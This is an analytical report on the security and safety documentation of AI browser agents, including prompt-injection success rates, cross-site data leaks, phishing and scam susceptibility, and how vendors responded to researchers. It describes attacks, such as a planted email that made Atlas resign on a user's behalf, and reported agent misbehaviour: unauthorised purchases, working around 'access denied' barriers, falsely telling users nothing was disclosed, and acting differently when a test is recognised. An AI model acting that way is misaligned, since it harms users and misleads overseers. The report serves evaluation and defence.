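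By July 2026, The Decoder had reported an attack success rate of zero for Opus 5 across 129 browser scenarios. If those scenarios were a random sample, the true share of vulnerable scenarios would be below about 2.3%, with 95% confidence. Real attackers don't sample at random, though, and will concentrate on whatever works. The same report says that attacks on Opus 5 still succeeded 2.0% of the time within 15 attempts on Gray Swan's broader test, down from 5.5% for Opus 4.8. That result fits badly with the headline's suggestion that Anthropic may have solved the problem.

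OpenAI's recent figures show the same pattern. On its own automated test of hidden instructions in outside content, OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 Sol, the previous model, resisted 96.23% of attacks and Astra resisted 99.79%. The share of attacks that succeeded therefore fell about eighteenfold, from 3.77% to 0.21%. On Gray Swan's 1,810 attacks, the share that succeeded within 15 attempts fell about threefold, from 27.0% to 8.5%.

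Part of that difference may come from OpenAI's use of GPT-Red, an automated attacker, in both training and the internal test. Because the model learns from attacks that GPT-Red generates, it could become especially good at resisting that attacker's style. The two tests also count attempts differently, so their improvement factors aren't exactly comparable. Even so, the threefold figure is the safer estimate for the open web, where GPT-Red doesn't write the attacks.

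Gray Swan's results are the closest to a common measure, and Opus 5 does better than Astra on them. The comparison holds only if both companies used the same selection of attacks and similar safeguards. OpenAI's 8.5% is also an average across coding, tool use and computer use. If Astra follows the pattern Opus 4.6 showed, its rate for computer use alone could be higher.

Fortune (December 2025) reported that OpenAI regarded some attacks on AI browsers as likely to persist. The 2026 results show such attacks succeeding much less often in tests, which doesn't contradict that view. A single failure is enough for an always-on agent with mailbox access to leak a password reset code.

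### Unwanted purchases and leaks

An agent can do harm without any attacker. Astra's card has the most detailed published figures on such harm, from tests in realistic workplace applications for email, messaging, web browsing, project management and sales. OpenAI set traps in the tasks, such as ambiguous instructions, near-identical items and confusing permissions, but made sure each task could be completed safely. It then counted what it calls misaligned outcomes, such as a payment the user hadn't authorised.

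OpenAI ran each model twice, first without the confirmation policy (the instructions on when to ask for approval) and then with it. Users' agents have the policy by default.

| Unintended outcome | GPT-5.6 Sol without policy | GPT-5.6 Sol with policy | Astra without policy | Astra with policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any | 18.8% | 8.0% | 3.4% | 3.0% |
| Unauthorised transaction | 38.0% | 7.4% | 6.8% | 4.3% |
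| Data sent where it should not go | 14.1% | 8.8% | 4.3% | 4.5% |
| Unauthorised message to an outsider | 12.9% | 8.4% | 1.7% | 1.4% |
| Destructive action | 2.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Weakened security | 8.1% | 1.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

With a page of policy instructions, the older model's unauthorised transactions fell by about 80%. Astra had a much lower rate without the policy, and adding it made little difference to the overall rate. Astra's rate for leaked data rose by 0.2 points with the policy, but this may be noise because the table gives neither the number of tasks nor margins of error.

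Astra's lead over its predecessor, Sol, is smaller under the default settings users get, which include the policy. Astra's overall rate was a little over a third of Sol's with the policy, and between a fifth and a sixth without it. With the policy, GPT-5.6 Terra, another model in the older family, made unauthorised transactions in 4.6% of tests and leaked data in 4.6%, almost the same as Astra. Astra's main advantage over Terra was that it contacted outsiders without permission far less often (1.4% against 6.6%).

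Unauthorised transactions occurred in 4.3% of tests, or about one in 23. OpenAI designed the tests to provoke such errors, so they should be far rarer in ordinary use. But the rate shows that a model instructed to ask for confirmation can still act without it, unless the surrounding code enforces that step.

These figures also can't be used to extend the Operator series. In 2025 OpenAI measured how often the agent asked when it should have, whereas the Astra table shows how often something went wrong. An agent might fail to ask and still choose the right train, or ask and then do something else. A buyer would want both measures for the same agent, along with the number of unnecessary questions.

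Another pair of results in the same card shows how much test design matters. In the workplace tests, Astra circumvented restrictions in 0.0% of cases and GPT-5.6 Sol in at most 0.4%. Another OpenAI test begins just after the agent has met a barrier, such as an "access denied" message, and checks whether it looks for a way around. At the highest reasoning setting, Astra did so in 19% of runs and Sol in 64%. Most of the situations were low-stakes, and OpenAI had switched off the outer safeguards. Even so, the 19% figure is more useful than the 0.0% figure to a site operator whose page turns an agent away.

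In another OpenAI test, the agent was given a browsing task and had access to a message board full of instructions to disclose private information or approve illicit access. Sol engaged with the board in 84% of runs and followed the instructions in 52%. Astra engaged with it in 27% of runs and never followed the instructions. OpenAI revised the test repeatedly until it produced bad behaviour, so the difference between the models is more informative than either model's rates.

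Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 4.6 reports an increase in overly agentic behaviour in computer-use settings, meaning that the model did more than the user had asked. So a newer model may improve on one measure of safety and get worse on another.

### An agent that never stops reading email

On 29 September 2026 OpenAI added an appendix on a new product, dots, to the Astra card. A dot is an always-on agent with its own cloud computer and browser. It handles recurring work and follows up by text message, email and Slack. The appendix is closer to an agent-specific card than the rest of the document is, because OpenAI tested the model inside the software that runs dots.

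The main worry with such an agent is its exposure to attacks. In one test, each of 100 runs delivered 500 emails to a dot, including 166 attacks that GPT-Red had written to make the dot leak information, forward mail or divert payments. OpenAI gave GPT-Red the dot's confirmation policy, its task and a description of its tools, but none of the 16,600 attack emails succeeded. In a second test, GPT-Red repeatedly refined an email using the dot's responses, and each new version went to a dot with no memory of the earlier ones. All 2,638 valid attempts, spread over 100 chains, failed.

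If every attack email were an independent trial, zero successful attacks would put the true success rate below about 0.02%, with 95% confidence. But emails in one run share a task, a dot and an author. If the run is the proper unit, 100 runs without a successful attack only put the risk per run below about 3%. The right answer lies somewhere between, and the appendix doesn't show where. GPT-Red also belongs to the family of attackers that OpenAI used to train Astra.

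OpenAI had internal and external human testers pose as coworkers, marketplaces and other agents. The testers failed to send data from a company address to a private one, but they exposed problems with sensitive disclosures and with when the dot asks for approval. OpenAI changed the confirmation policies and retested selected scenarios. It says it is still working on known vulnerabilities and considers the conditions for exploiting them demanding enough to justify launching. It does not report the testers' success rate before or after the changes, which would have been the most informative number in the appendix.

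### Which product do the figures describe?

A product can change after its documentation is published. In May 2025 OpenAI (2025) replaced the GPT-4o model in Operator with one based on its newer o3, but the version for developers stayed on GPT-4o, so for a time "Operator" referred to two different models. OpenAI properly documented the change in an addendum to the o3 system card. The addendum's table of risks and safeguards lists the same defences as before: training against prompt injection, the monitor, confirmations, and watch mode, which was compulsory on sites such as email. But a business using the developer version would have had to notice that the addendum didn't cover its agent.

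The dedicated cards for ChatGPT agent and Gemini 2.5 Computer Use came later in 2025. When OpenAI assessed Astra, it was still running the image tests it had introduced for ChatGPT agent. Google's card can't cover the confirmation code that each business writes.

In 2026, results on computer use mostly appear in system cards for base models. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 4.8 and its card for Opus 5 are both general reports on a model, and the Opus 5 card covers malicious computer use and prompt injection under agentic safety. Willison (2026) quotes Anthropic's Boris Cherny describing the Opus 5 injection results as "a bit buried in the system card", with a pointer to page 73. The data may be better than in 2025, but someone deciding whether to install Claude in Chrome has to know to look for it in a model's system card.

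OpenAI's cards are also hard to compare over time. OpenAI has retired two older injection tests because recent models pass nearly all of them, and it warns that scores from earlier cards generally can't be compared with new ones. This is sensible for a company trying to find its models' remaining faults, but it means outsiders can't track how scores changed from Operator to Astra.

### Posts about safeguards

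On 8 September 2026, Meta launched Muse, an agent that works in a browser on Meta's own machines, and published an announcement for consumers and a post for engineers. Search Engine Journal counted the terms "risk", "attack", "attacker", "mistake", "untrusted" and "prompt injection" in both texts and found none in the announcement and 39 in the engineering post.

Word count is a crude measure, and a technical post has more reason to discuss attackers, so the quoted passages are better evidence. Meta promised consumers privacy, safety and security protections "that no other agent provides", but told engineers that "Muse can and will still make mistakes" and that it had designed the system on the assumption that the agent may be under attack. The announcement links to the engineering post, so Meta hid nothing, and Search Engine Journal found real mechanisms behind each of its claims. But a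 consumer who read only the announcement would have no reason to supervise a payment.

Only the engineering post says that Muse's browsing will look like the user's own activity to the sites it visits. It also offers up to $130,000 for a successful prompt injection that affects one user, and up to $300,000 for security reports in general. Rewards that large should attract serious testers, and they are evidence that Meta wants to hear about failures. They don't replace an attack success rate, though, and none appears in the passages Search Engine Journal quotes from the two texts.

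OpenAI's documents show a milder version of the same split. *Safety overview* (2026), a short summary of the Astra card, describes Astra as "significantly less likely" than its predecessor to carry out unauthorised transactions or lose data, but gives no rates. Only the full card reports that the default agent still made an unauthorised transaction in one in 23 tests.

Anthropic's October 2026 account of Claude Duet explains the agent's defences in more detail than most. Duet is a proactive agent that watches connected accounts and works in a cloud browser while the user is away. According to Help Net Security's *Anthropic details what stops Claude Duet from going rogue*, the user sees the proposed action, its destination and its content before approving it. Every payment needs approval. Duet is not allowed to trade securities or move money between bank accounts, even with approval.

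A second automated check compares each action with what the user wanted. It runs outside the model performing the task, so an attacker can't use an instruction hidden in a web page to answer the approval request on the user's behalf. This is a better design than a policy that exists only in the model's instructions, at least against injection, because the attacker has to defeat two separate systems. Help Net Security lists tests on routine tasks, tasks with injected instructions, and scenarios that tempt the agent to exceed its authority. It also mentions that an outside firm examined the service with access to its source code. It reports no results from the tests or the examination, so it doesn't show how much better the design is. Further testing was still under way on the cloud browser, which is exposed to hostile pages, and the sign-in form, which handles passwords.

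Anthropic concedes that people who get too many approval requests learn to tap through them. It would be useful to know what share of bad actions real users approve, but Anthropic doesn't report this. The Operator card didn't report it in 2025 either, even though its 90% claim depended on it.

Perplexity's BrowseSafe paper presents research on prompt injection and can't substitute for the missing evaluation of the finished Comet browser.

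Google's *Mirror Dimension for Agents*, from November 2026, mostly describes how to build a better test. Google built an imitation web so that it could run Chrome's auto browse agent through thousands of actions without using real sites. When the agent goes to YouTube's normal address, a local program intercepts the request and returns a synthetic copy of the site. The program also produces security certificates that the test browser is set to trust, because Chrome would otherwise block the page as a forgery. Every run starts from the same clean state, so the side effects of one test can't carry over to the next.

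AI agents also build the sites. One writes a specification, another writes the code, and a group of critics clicks through the result and reports faults. Google controls every layer of the page, so it can plant an attack at any step of a task, whether in the visible text, an image, the hidden labels meant for screen readers or the structured tools that some sites offer to agents. A fixed list of malicious pages would miss most of those combinations.

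Google did this partly because agents can notice that they are being tested and then behave differently. It found that agents could recognise a test from a site that seemed unfinished or an address that pointed to a sandbox. In coding tasks, OpenAI found signs in Astra's written reasoning that it had recognised a test in 8.8% of simulated runs, compared with 0.75% in the original traffic and 2.6% for GPT-5.6 Sol. If a model is more careful when it suspects a test, the rates of unsafe behaviour measured in tests are too low, and the error may grow as models get better at telling tests from real use.

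## What have outside testers found that developers' documents left out?

Developers have published a good deal about how often a hostile page can hijack an agent, but outside testers have mostly found related problems that OpenAI's and Anthropic's published rates cover little of. In several products, the browser no longer keeps one website's data away from another once an agent is reading and typing. Some agents also browse without the warnings that would stop a person at a phishing page, give personal details to sites that don't need them, or fall for ordinary scams. Most of the tests are small, and two of the products, Atlas and ChatGPT agent, no longer exist, so the studies are better evidence about which failures to look for than about how safe any agent is now.

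### Keeping websites apart

Browsers have had a rule called the same-origin policy since 1995, according to the University of Washington. It stops code on one website from reading another site's data, even when one site is embedded in the other, as adverts often are, so someone can safely keep a bank account open in one tab and a dubious site in another. The policy doesn't stop the user from copying text between tabs. An agent that reads and types like a user can do the same, and it may follow instructions placed on a hostile page.

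In *Agentic Browsers and the Same-Origin Policy*, Roesner and Kohlbrenner (2026) tested how seven browser products with AI assistants handle that policy. In late January and early February 2026, they built harmless test sites, manually gave each assistant the same kinds of requests, and recorded what it read and did. They tested Atlas with and without its Agent Mode.

| Product | Reads embedded content from another site | Reads passwords shown as dots | Types into a page at the user's request | Acts on instructions in the page |
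|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atlas, Agent Mode | Yes | Yes, if logged in | Yes | Yes |
| Atlas, ordinary mode | No | No | With permission | With permission |
| Claude in Chrome | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Gemini in Chrome | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Comet | Yes | No | Yes, except passwords | No |
| Edge with Copilot | No | No | No | No |
| Brave Leo | No | No | No | No |
| Firefox AI Mode | No | No | No | No |

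The last three could not or would not type into a page, so they are closer to reading assistants than to computer-using agents. Firefox's is the most restricted because it receives a page's text only when the user presses a button to summarise it. The four most capable products are also the only ones that read across the boundary between sites.

Roesner and Kohlbrenner used that access to build a working attack on Atlas in Agent Mode. A test page obtained the contents of a different site embedded in it, and an embedded page obtained the contents of the site around it. The second case is more worrying because an advert inside a webmail page could in principle take text from the user's emails. The first matters less in practice because many sensitive sites block embedding and embedded content seldom includes secrets.

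Roesner and Kohlbrenner's simple test instructions failed on Claude in Chrome, Gemini in Chrome and Comet, in some cases because the assistant cited a rule against obeying web content. But if a better-disguised instruction worked, the browser's separation of websites would no longer limit the damage. Claude in Chrome carries an extra risk because it can run its own code inside a page, including in content embedded from another site. On their project page, the researchers caution users against Claude in Chrome in particular.

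How serious this is depends on how easily an attacker can hijack the agent, which the study didn't try to measure. To test whether an assistant obeys a page, the user told it to do what the page instructed, which is much easier than fooling an agent that is working on another task. Microsoft helped fund the work, and its Edge browser was on the safer side of the comparison. The test sites are public, so anyone who suspects bias can repeat the comparison.

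Developers had disclosed part of this risk. Roesner and Kohlbrenner found that most write mainly about preventing prompt injection. Google also describes limiting its agent to sites related to the task, but it is unclear how the software decides which sites are related. Anthropic blocks its agent from some sensitive sites, such as banks. Neither company reports how often data crosses from one site to another with its measure in place.

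### How often data crosses over

In June 2026, Wang, Chen and colleagues reported how often agents leaked private details from one site to another in *Same-Origin Policy for Agentic Browsers*. In each run, an agent first handled private details on one site, such as a pharmacy or an airline, and then did an ordinary task on a second site where an attacker had planted text. They counted a leak only if the agent wrote exactly the targeted details into the second site. Nearly all the sites were synthetic copies, so no real data was at risk.

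The test combined ten kinds of source with five kinds of destination, making 50 pairs. The team ran open-source agents 100 times on each pair but had to operate Atlas and Comet by hand, so it ran those only three times per pair. Three runs are too few to say much about any one pair, but the totals are more useful. Atlas, using GPT-5.5, leaked in 99 of 150 runs. Comet leaked in 92 of 150 with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and in 100 of 150 with Gemini 3.1 Pro. If the runs were independent, Atlas's true leak rate on this test would be roughly 58% to 74%.

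Atlas leaked most often on the destination where the attacker could control the whole page, in 29 of 30 runs. It leaked in 70 of 120 runs on the other four destinations, where the attacker could only post among other people's content.

These rates are far above the ones that developers publish, which would not have led a reader to expect Atlas to leak in two-thirds of runs. OpenAI reported a rate of 27.0% within 15 attempts for GPT-5.6 Sol, a slightly newer model, on Gray Swan's attacks. The two tests differ in many ways, and Wang and colleagues tailored their planted text to the page and the user's task, as a determined attacker would. The 2026 improvements may have removed much of the problem, but nobody has published the same test on GPT-6 Astra or Opus 5 in a finished browser product.

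Leaks can also happen without an attacker, though apparently in a narrower set of cases. Wang and colleagues asked the open-source browser BrowserOS to summarise a page that contained embedded content from another site, and to put the summary in a text box on that page. The summary included the other site's data every time. They saw no leaks when the agent visited the two sites one after the other and neither contained planted text.

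They also built a defence for BrowserOS. It labels each piece of data with the site it came from, keeps the label when the model rewrites the data, and asks the user before the agent types it into a different site. Leaks on their test fell to zero, and the agent ran about 2% to 6% slower. This is encouraging because the defence doesn't depend on the model noticing an attack, but the user has to read the question. Roesner and Kohlbrenner point to older research in which people often ignored security warnings or tired of them.

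Defences can also fail because of bugs. Mudryi, Chaklosh and Wójcik (2025) reviewed the source code of Browser Use for *The Hidden Dangers of Browsing AI Agents* and found a flaw in the feature that restricts which websites the agent can visit, so a business relying on a list of permitted sites would have had less protection than it thought.

Labelling data may not stop an agent from leaking private information through its choices. Suppose a user's account on one site shows which organisation they belong to, and a second site offers different routes for different organisations. An agent that picks the matching route reveals the user's affiliation to the second site without typing it. In *AgentTell* (2026), agents that had read the user's affiliation chose the matching route in 90.3% of sessions, even though the user had asked them to keep it private.

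In the *AgentTell* experiments, agents revealed private information through their actions in 61.1% of sessions, even though they were explicitly told not to and no attacker was involved. In 34.5% of those leaking sessions, or about a fifth of all sessions, the agent's final message assured the user that it had disclosed nothing, which would leave the user with a false record of what happened. OpenAI's Astra card reports that the agent sent data where it should not go in 4.5% of tests with the confirmation policy. This is the same class of risk, but a count of data sent could easily miss a click that reveals private information.

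### Missing warnings and overshared details

Ukani, Haddadi and colleagues (2025) ran 15 checks on eight agents for *Privacy Practices of Browser Agents*. They counted only risks that an agent added to those of an ordinary browser, and reported 30 vulnerabilities, with at least one in each product. Seven of the 30 are the same issue in different products: the AI model runs on a company's servers, so the content of each page is sent there. This reduces users' privacy, but developers disclose it and most users would expect it.

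Excluding it leaves 23 findings, and every product still has at least one. Browserbase's Director has six and Browser Use has five. ChatGPT agent, Claude Computer Use and Amazon's Nova Act have three each, while Comet, Claude in Chrome and Google's Project Mariner have one each. The totals don't measure severity, since accepting a cookie banner counts as much as giving away a password.

The most widespread failure was a lack of phishing warnings. Browsers such as Chrome check addresses against a shared list of dangerous sites and show a full-page warning when one matches. Ukani and colleagues sent each of the eight agents to a harmless test page on that list, and six gave no warning. For the other two, both from Anthropic, the warning came from the browser they ran in. Without a warning, an agent sorting someone's email might follow a link to a fake bank and ask the user to log in there,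 and the user may assume that the agent has checked the site.

Director also failed to warn when a site's security certificate, which helps a browser confirm that it has reached the real site, was invalid. Browser Use did show a warning for one kind of invalid certificate, but the Claude model operating it clicked through the warning to finish the task.

To test whether the agents would leak personal information, the researchers invented a user called Sarah and gave the agents her details through channels such as an earlier chat. They asked each agent to find the cheapest shoes on a site whose pages requested those details. Some pages offered a discount for providing them, while others hid the price until the agent provided them.

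Claude Computer Use and Director disclosed Sarah's email address, login, age, gender, sexual orientation and race, even when the price was visible without them. Director also disclosed her credit card number. Claude Computer Use's output stated that it would do the same, but an alert stopped the agent. Claude in Chrome shared only her age and postcode, and only when the page hid the price. Most of the other agents entered made-up values or reported that they couldn't get the price, as a careful person might.

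Five of the study's 15 checks found no problem in any product. All eight agents upgraded or blocked insecure connections, and Comet blocked more tracking than an ordinary Chrome installation.

Developers' documents had partly covered these problems. Anthropic warns users that Claude can see private documents, but doesn't report how often it passes on information from them. OpenAI's Operator card includes no measure that would show that a standard phishing warning had disappeared. This omission is surprising because checking for the warning takes only one visit to a public test page.

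### Tricks designed for people

An agent told to buy a watch may buy one from a fake shop simply because the site looks like a shop. The site needn't contain any hidden instructions, so a scanner for prompt injection has little to detect, and an agent with a prompt injection success rate of zero could still pay a fraudster.

*WAAA! Web Adversaries Against Agentic Browsers* (2026) lists 20 attacks, some specific to AI models and some that criminals already use on people, and implements 18 of them. Ten older web threats reappeared, often in a more harmful form, once page content could influence an agent. Fourteen of the attacks were also tested on four major models from several companies, and they worked there too. This suggests that changing the model would not be enough to prevent them. Because the agent can't tell a step in its task from a step in a scam, the paper describes it as a "confused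 deputy", a long-standing computer security term for a program that can be tricked into using its legitimate powers for someone else.

*WAAA!* overstates how new its subject is when it claims that earlier research looked only at prompt injection. *When Bots Take the Bait* (2026) had already studied social engineering (manipulating someone's trust) against web agents, and Ukani and colleagues had tested phishing warnings. *WAAA!* does add breadth, and its comparison of four models makes the problem hard to dismiss as a bug in one product.

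For *I Strongly Suspect This Website Is a Scam*, researchers built 91 deceptive websites and 10 honest counterparts. They registered their plan in advance, which makes it harder to choose favourable results afterwards. They found the deceptive sites highly effective at extracting sensitive personal data from leading agents. An agent can suspect that a site is fraudulent and still submit the user's details, a pattern the researchers call "detection without defense". If that is right, teaching a model to spot more scams will achieve little unless it also stops when it suspects one.

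### Demonstrations by security companies

Security companies sell protection against the problems they report, and they choose which attacks to publish. Their demonstrations can prove that a failure is possible but seldom show how common it is.

Guardio's *Scamlexity* describes using an AI website builder to make a convincing fake Walmart shop and sending Comet to buy from it. CyberInsider reports that Guardio also tried a live phishing page imitating the bank Wells Fargo, and a page with planted instructions. Comet failed important safety checks in all three scenarios, often acting without asking the user. Three scenarios chosen by an interested party can't establish a failure rate. But the result is probably not a fluke, because it agrees with what Ukani and colleagues found when they tested Comet's phishing warnings, and with the academic work on scams.

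In *Lack of isolation in agentic browsers resurfaces old vulnerabilities* (2026), the security firm Trail of Bits reached nearly the same conclusion as the University of Washington team. In January it demonstrated data theft and confusion between logged-in sessions, and advised developers to extend the same-origin policy to their agents. Because the two groups have different incentives and reached this diagnosis within a few months of each other, their agreement is stronger evidence than either demonstration alone.

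Developers rely heavily on asking users to approve an agent's actions, but approval prompts did not reliably stop every attack in a group called PleaseFix, according to PointGuard AI's *PleaseFix Hijacks Agentic Browsers Without User Approval*. It reports that the attacks redirected Atlas and Claude in Chrome across services where the user was signed in, and reached email, files and accounts. The article is a vendor's summary of someone else's research and draws on press coverage. It gives no success rate, and the research did not confirm widespread use by criminals. OpenAI has published how often its agent asks for approval, but buyers also need to know how often an attack gets past the approval step, and that figure is missing.

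### Do agents still attempt what chat models refuse?

The tests above mostly concern an innocent user and a hostile or careless environment. *Refusal-Trained LLMs Are Easily Jailbroken as Browser Agents*, a 2024 paper by Kumar, Lau and colleagues, instead examined users who want help with something harmful. Its test, BrowserART, has 100 such requests, which according to Ukani and colleagues include designing a phishing email and guessing the password to a social media account. Companies could cite a model's refusals in chat as evidence of safety, but models that refused harmful requests in chat attempted them when operating a browser.

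BrowserART's results for particular models are now out of date. OpenAI and Anthropic have since tested refusals in agents directly and published the rates, so developers have come to disclose this class of risk. Those rates suggest that the gap between refusals in chat and refusals as an agent is smaller than in 2024, but measuring it would require giving the same model the same requests in both settings.

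*Harness Matters* (2026) compares the security of web agents across different harnesses, the software around the model, to find where the agents' defences come from. It notes that earlier findings are often tied to specific agents. Results from Wang and colleagues show how large the harness's effect can be, though they concern planted text rather than harmful users. With GPT-5.4 as the model, an older research agent called SeeAct leaked private data from an online shop to a Reddit page in 93% of runs, while BrowserOS did so in 42%.

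A model's behaviour in chat is therefore probably still a poor guide to its behaviour in a browser. It is less clear whether today's models still attempt harmful tasks in a browser that they would refuse in conversation, because the newer independent studies of finished products have focused on hostile websites.

### How the developers responded

Ukani and colleagues sent 13 reports to developers in October and November 2025, and Roesner and Kohlbrenner contacted all seven companies whose products they tested. The table gives each developer's response as the researchers recorded it. Some open cases may have changed since then.

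| Developer | Response to the privacy study, by December 2025 | Response to the same-origin study, by April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | Patched the missing phishing warnings | No reply, or declined (accounts differ) |
| OpenAI | Dismissed the report on phishing warnings | Declined the report |
| Google | Gave the report its second-highest priority and was investigating | Acknowledged it |
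| Anthropic | Asked for more information on three reports | No reply |
| Amazon | Paid a reward and was investigating | Not tested |
| Browserbase | Dismissed four reports | Not tested |
| Browser Use | No response to two reports | Not tested |
| Microsoft and Brave | Not tested | Acknowledged it |
| Mozilla (Firefox) | Not tested | No reply, though one account says it declined |

Only one of the 13 privacy reports ended in a recorded patch, which slightly understates the repairs. Browserbase dismissed a complaint that Director ran on a browser 16 major versions out of date, but it had updated the browser by 13 November 2025. Perplexity's patch has limits because the shared list contains only sites that someone has already reported, so a new fake shop would not be on it.

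In one of Anthropic's three cases, its model clicked through a certificate warning in Browser Use, a flaw that could be attributed to either company. The researchers reported it to Anthropic as the model provider, but Browser Use could also have prevented it by not letting the model dismiss such warnings. Neither company's tests would necessarily cover the model and Browser Use together.

OpenAI declined the same-origin report because Roesner and Kohlbrenner had not supplied a complete prompt injection attack. They were reporting a design weakness that determines how much damage any future injection can do. Requiring a working attack may help a company filter out speculative reports, but it also means that such a weakness may go unrecorded until someone exploits it. Google, Microsoft and Brave engaged with the report without a working attack on their products, and Roesner described the exchanges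 as "really good". She and Kohlbrenner don't claim to have a complete fix that preserves the agents' capabilities.

Trail of Bits had the least success working with vendors. The affected vendors declined to coordinate disclosure, and the firm published its findings without naming any products. Users of an agentic browser therefore can't tell whether theirs was among those the firm broke into.

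## Why might documentation for these agents lag?

The best-supported explanation is that developers write safety reports for new models but often not for new products built around existing ones. Documentation also seems to depend more on who built the agent than on whether it operates a screen. Developers have said little about why they do or don't publish, so any account of their motives involves some guesswork.

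| Explanation | What it predicts | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Developers test the base model and treat the agent as covered | Results for the model, few for the agent | Practice documented; motive is the Index authors' interpretation |
| Model and agent come from different companies | Firms that rent a model publish less | Index authors' interpretation |
| Agents on the live web are hard to test | Fewest results for browser agents | Difficulty documented; effect on publishing is conjecture |
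| Products change faster than reports | Late or outdated documents | Turnover documented; effect is conjecture |
| Publishing weaknesses helps attackers or invites lawsuits | Silence about unfixed flaws | Partly documented for attackers; conjecture for lawsuits |
| The agent has to pass for a human visitor | Silence about conduct on websites | Conjecture |
| Businesses ask for certificates and consumers ask for nothing comparable | Certificates for business products, little for consumer ones | Pattern documented; cause is conjecture |

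### One company, two products

The most useful comparison is between OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent and Atlas. One had much better documentation than the other, although both operated web pages with OpenAI's own models and they launched three months apart in 2025. Company size, country and dependence on another firm's model therefore can't explain the difference.

OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent had one blank among the AI Agent Index's eight safety fields, while its Atlas browser had between four and six. Atlas, UI-TARS-desktop and Mobile-Agent had 16 blanks in total. Staufer and colleagues name only Manus and Moonshot's agent as having seven, so every other agent had at most six, which means Atlas had at least four. Atlas was therefore documented no better than the browsers of Perplexity and Opera, which are much smaller companies than OpenAI.

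OpenAI wrote a long card for ChatGPT Agent in July and none for its browser, Atlas, in October. It may have seen ChatGPT Agent as a new model with new capabilities, and Atlas as a new place to use existing ones. This is an inference based on ChatGPT Agent's Index entry. As a precaution, OpenAI treated that launch as "High capability" in biology and chemistry, which triggered extra safeguards under its Preparedness Framework, the company's policy on severe risks. In explaining the decision, OpenAI referred to what "this model" might help a novice do. SecureBio, an outside organisation, tested the agent's biological capabilities, and OpenAI set up a bug bounty for biological risks specific to the agent.

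OpenAI did test Atlas. *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025), which OpenAI published two months after the launch, describes an automated attacker that learns from its successes and failures. The attacker drafts a malicious text and sends it to a simulator, which returns a full trace of how the browser agent would reason and act. The attacker then revises the text and tries again, repeating this several times.

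OpenAI found an attack in which a planted email contained instructions for the agent to send a resignation letter to the user's chief executive. When the user later asked for an out-of-office reply, the agent read the email and resigned on the user's behalf. OpenAI trained a new version of the agent's model against such attacks and released it to all Atlas users.

The post doesn't give an attack success rate from before or after that training. OpenAI could hardly have run this process without counting successful attacks, so Atlas is a fairly clear case of safety work that was done but mostly not published. It also shows that a new model version doesn't always come with a new card, since the Index's annotators still found none for Atlas at the end of the year.

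### The developer or the type of agent?

By the Index's looser count, three of its 30 agents have an agent-specific system card: ChatGPT Agent, Codex and Claude Code. (The fourth card covers Gemini 2.5 Computer Use, which isn't one of the 30.) All three are among the ten agents from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic in the full list on the AI Agent Index website. If the three cards were assigned to agents at random, there would be about a 3% chance that all of them would go to those ten agents, and about a 57% chance that none would go to the five browser agents.

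So the lack of cards in the browser category needs no special explanation, but their concentration in three companies probably does. The calculation is rough because a company decides on several products at once, so the agents aren't independent.

Large companies don't always publish cards for their agents. None of the agents in the Index from Alibaba, ByteDance, IBM or SAP has one. Microsoft's Copilot agents have no card either, although Staufer and colleagues place Microsoft among the companies with the most extensive safety reporting. They don't list it among those that run their own models. Resources and a habit of public reporting seem to help, but a card has appeared only where one company makes both the model and the agent.

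Chinese developers publish less safety documentation, although the comparison rests on five agents. Of their developers, only Z.ai, which makes AutoGLM, has a documented safety framework, while 14 of the other 25 agents refer to one. A gap this large would arise by chance about one time in six.

The difference in compliance standards is much harder to attribute to chance. Only five agents in the whole Index have no documented standard, and four of them are among the five Chinese agents. The AI Agent Index cautions that their compliance may not be public. The type of product may also matter. Mobile-Agent and UI-TARS-desktop are open-source software that people can run on their own machines, which leaves less of a hosted service for an auditor to certify. These are also two of the five browser agents, so some of the apparent weakness of browser agents may come from differences between countries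 or between open-source and commercial products.

### When the model's report has to cover the agent

Leon Staufer, who led the Index, told the University of Cambridge that many developers "tick the AI safety box" by concentrating on the underlying model. Anthropic's results for browser use in 2026, for example, appear in cards for its Opus models. Developers may not believe that these cards cover the whole agent. They may just find it convenient to put everything in one document.

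For some risks, a developer could reasonably reuse its model's test results when documenting an agent. OpenAI found that ChatGPT agent performed as well as its o3 model on a standard test for unsafe answers, so repeating that test for every product might add little. But a developer needs new results for prompt injection, because changing only the safeguards around Opus 4.5 cut the attack success rate in Chrome from 8.0% to 1.4%.

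A company that rents its model has a harder time relying on the provider's report. Opera chooses a model for each task, mainly from OpenAI and Google, and expects the mix to change, according to its entry in the AI Agent Index. A reader would need to know which models Opera Neon used on a given date, find the model card for each, and then guess at the effect of Opera's own software. The Index's annotators were unsure which model Comet runs on, so a reader could not even identify the model card to look for.

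Staufer and colleagues argue that this division of labour makes good evaluation difficult. The model provider can't foresee every tool, permission and setting, and the business using the agent can't inspect the model. With HubSpot's Breeze, the customer also writes the agent's instructions and decides which actions need approval. Each party can then assume that another is responsible for testing the finished agent. OpenAI avoided much of this problem with ChatGPT Agent because it controlled both the model and the software around it, and could see how people used the product.

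If lack of control over the model were the main cause, companies with their own models should have better documentation. The cards fit that prediction, but Atlas doesn't. The tie at the bottom of the Index doesn't fit either, because Moonshot has its own models and Manus appears to build on other companies' models. A company may need control of the model to do a full evaluation, but having that control clearly doesn't ensure that it publishes one.

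Sharing control with a model provider is a weak excuse for an agent developer to publish no safety documentation. Perplexity decides how Comet works and when it asks for approval, whichever model it uses. Perplexity could plant instructions in test pages and count how often Comet follows them, without the model provider's help. Academic researchers have run a similar test with much less access.

### Difficult tests and short-lived products

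An agent might encounter hostile text in emails, attachments, calendar invitations, shared documents, forums and any web page, a range that OpenAI describes as "effectively unbounded". An agent tested on the live web can also place real orders or send real messages. Pages may change between runs, and the outcome depends on which accounts the agent is signed in to. Google built its synthetic web to avoid such problems, but few small companies could afford to do the same.

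The difficulty of testing does not seem to be the deciding factor. Agents that work on the open web should be the hardest to test, but in the Index's revised figures, enterprise agents have slightly more gaps than browser agents. HubSpot's Breeze works mainly inside a company's databases and internal tools, which Staufer and colleagues call a natural sandbox, yet HubSpot published no results from its outside penetration test.

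The outside studies of phishing warnings and the same-origin policy showed that useful tests can also be cheap. The difficulty of testing is a good reason to report wide margins of error or to cover only some kinds of website, but a much weaker reason to report no figures at all.

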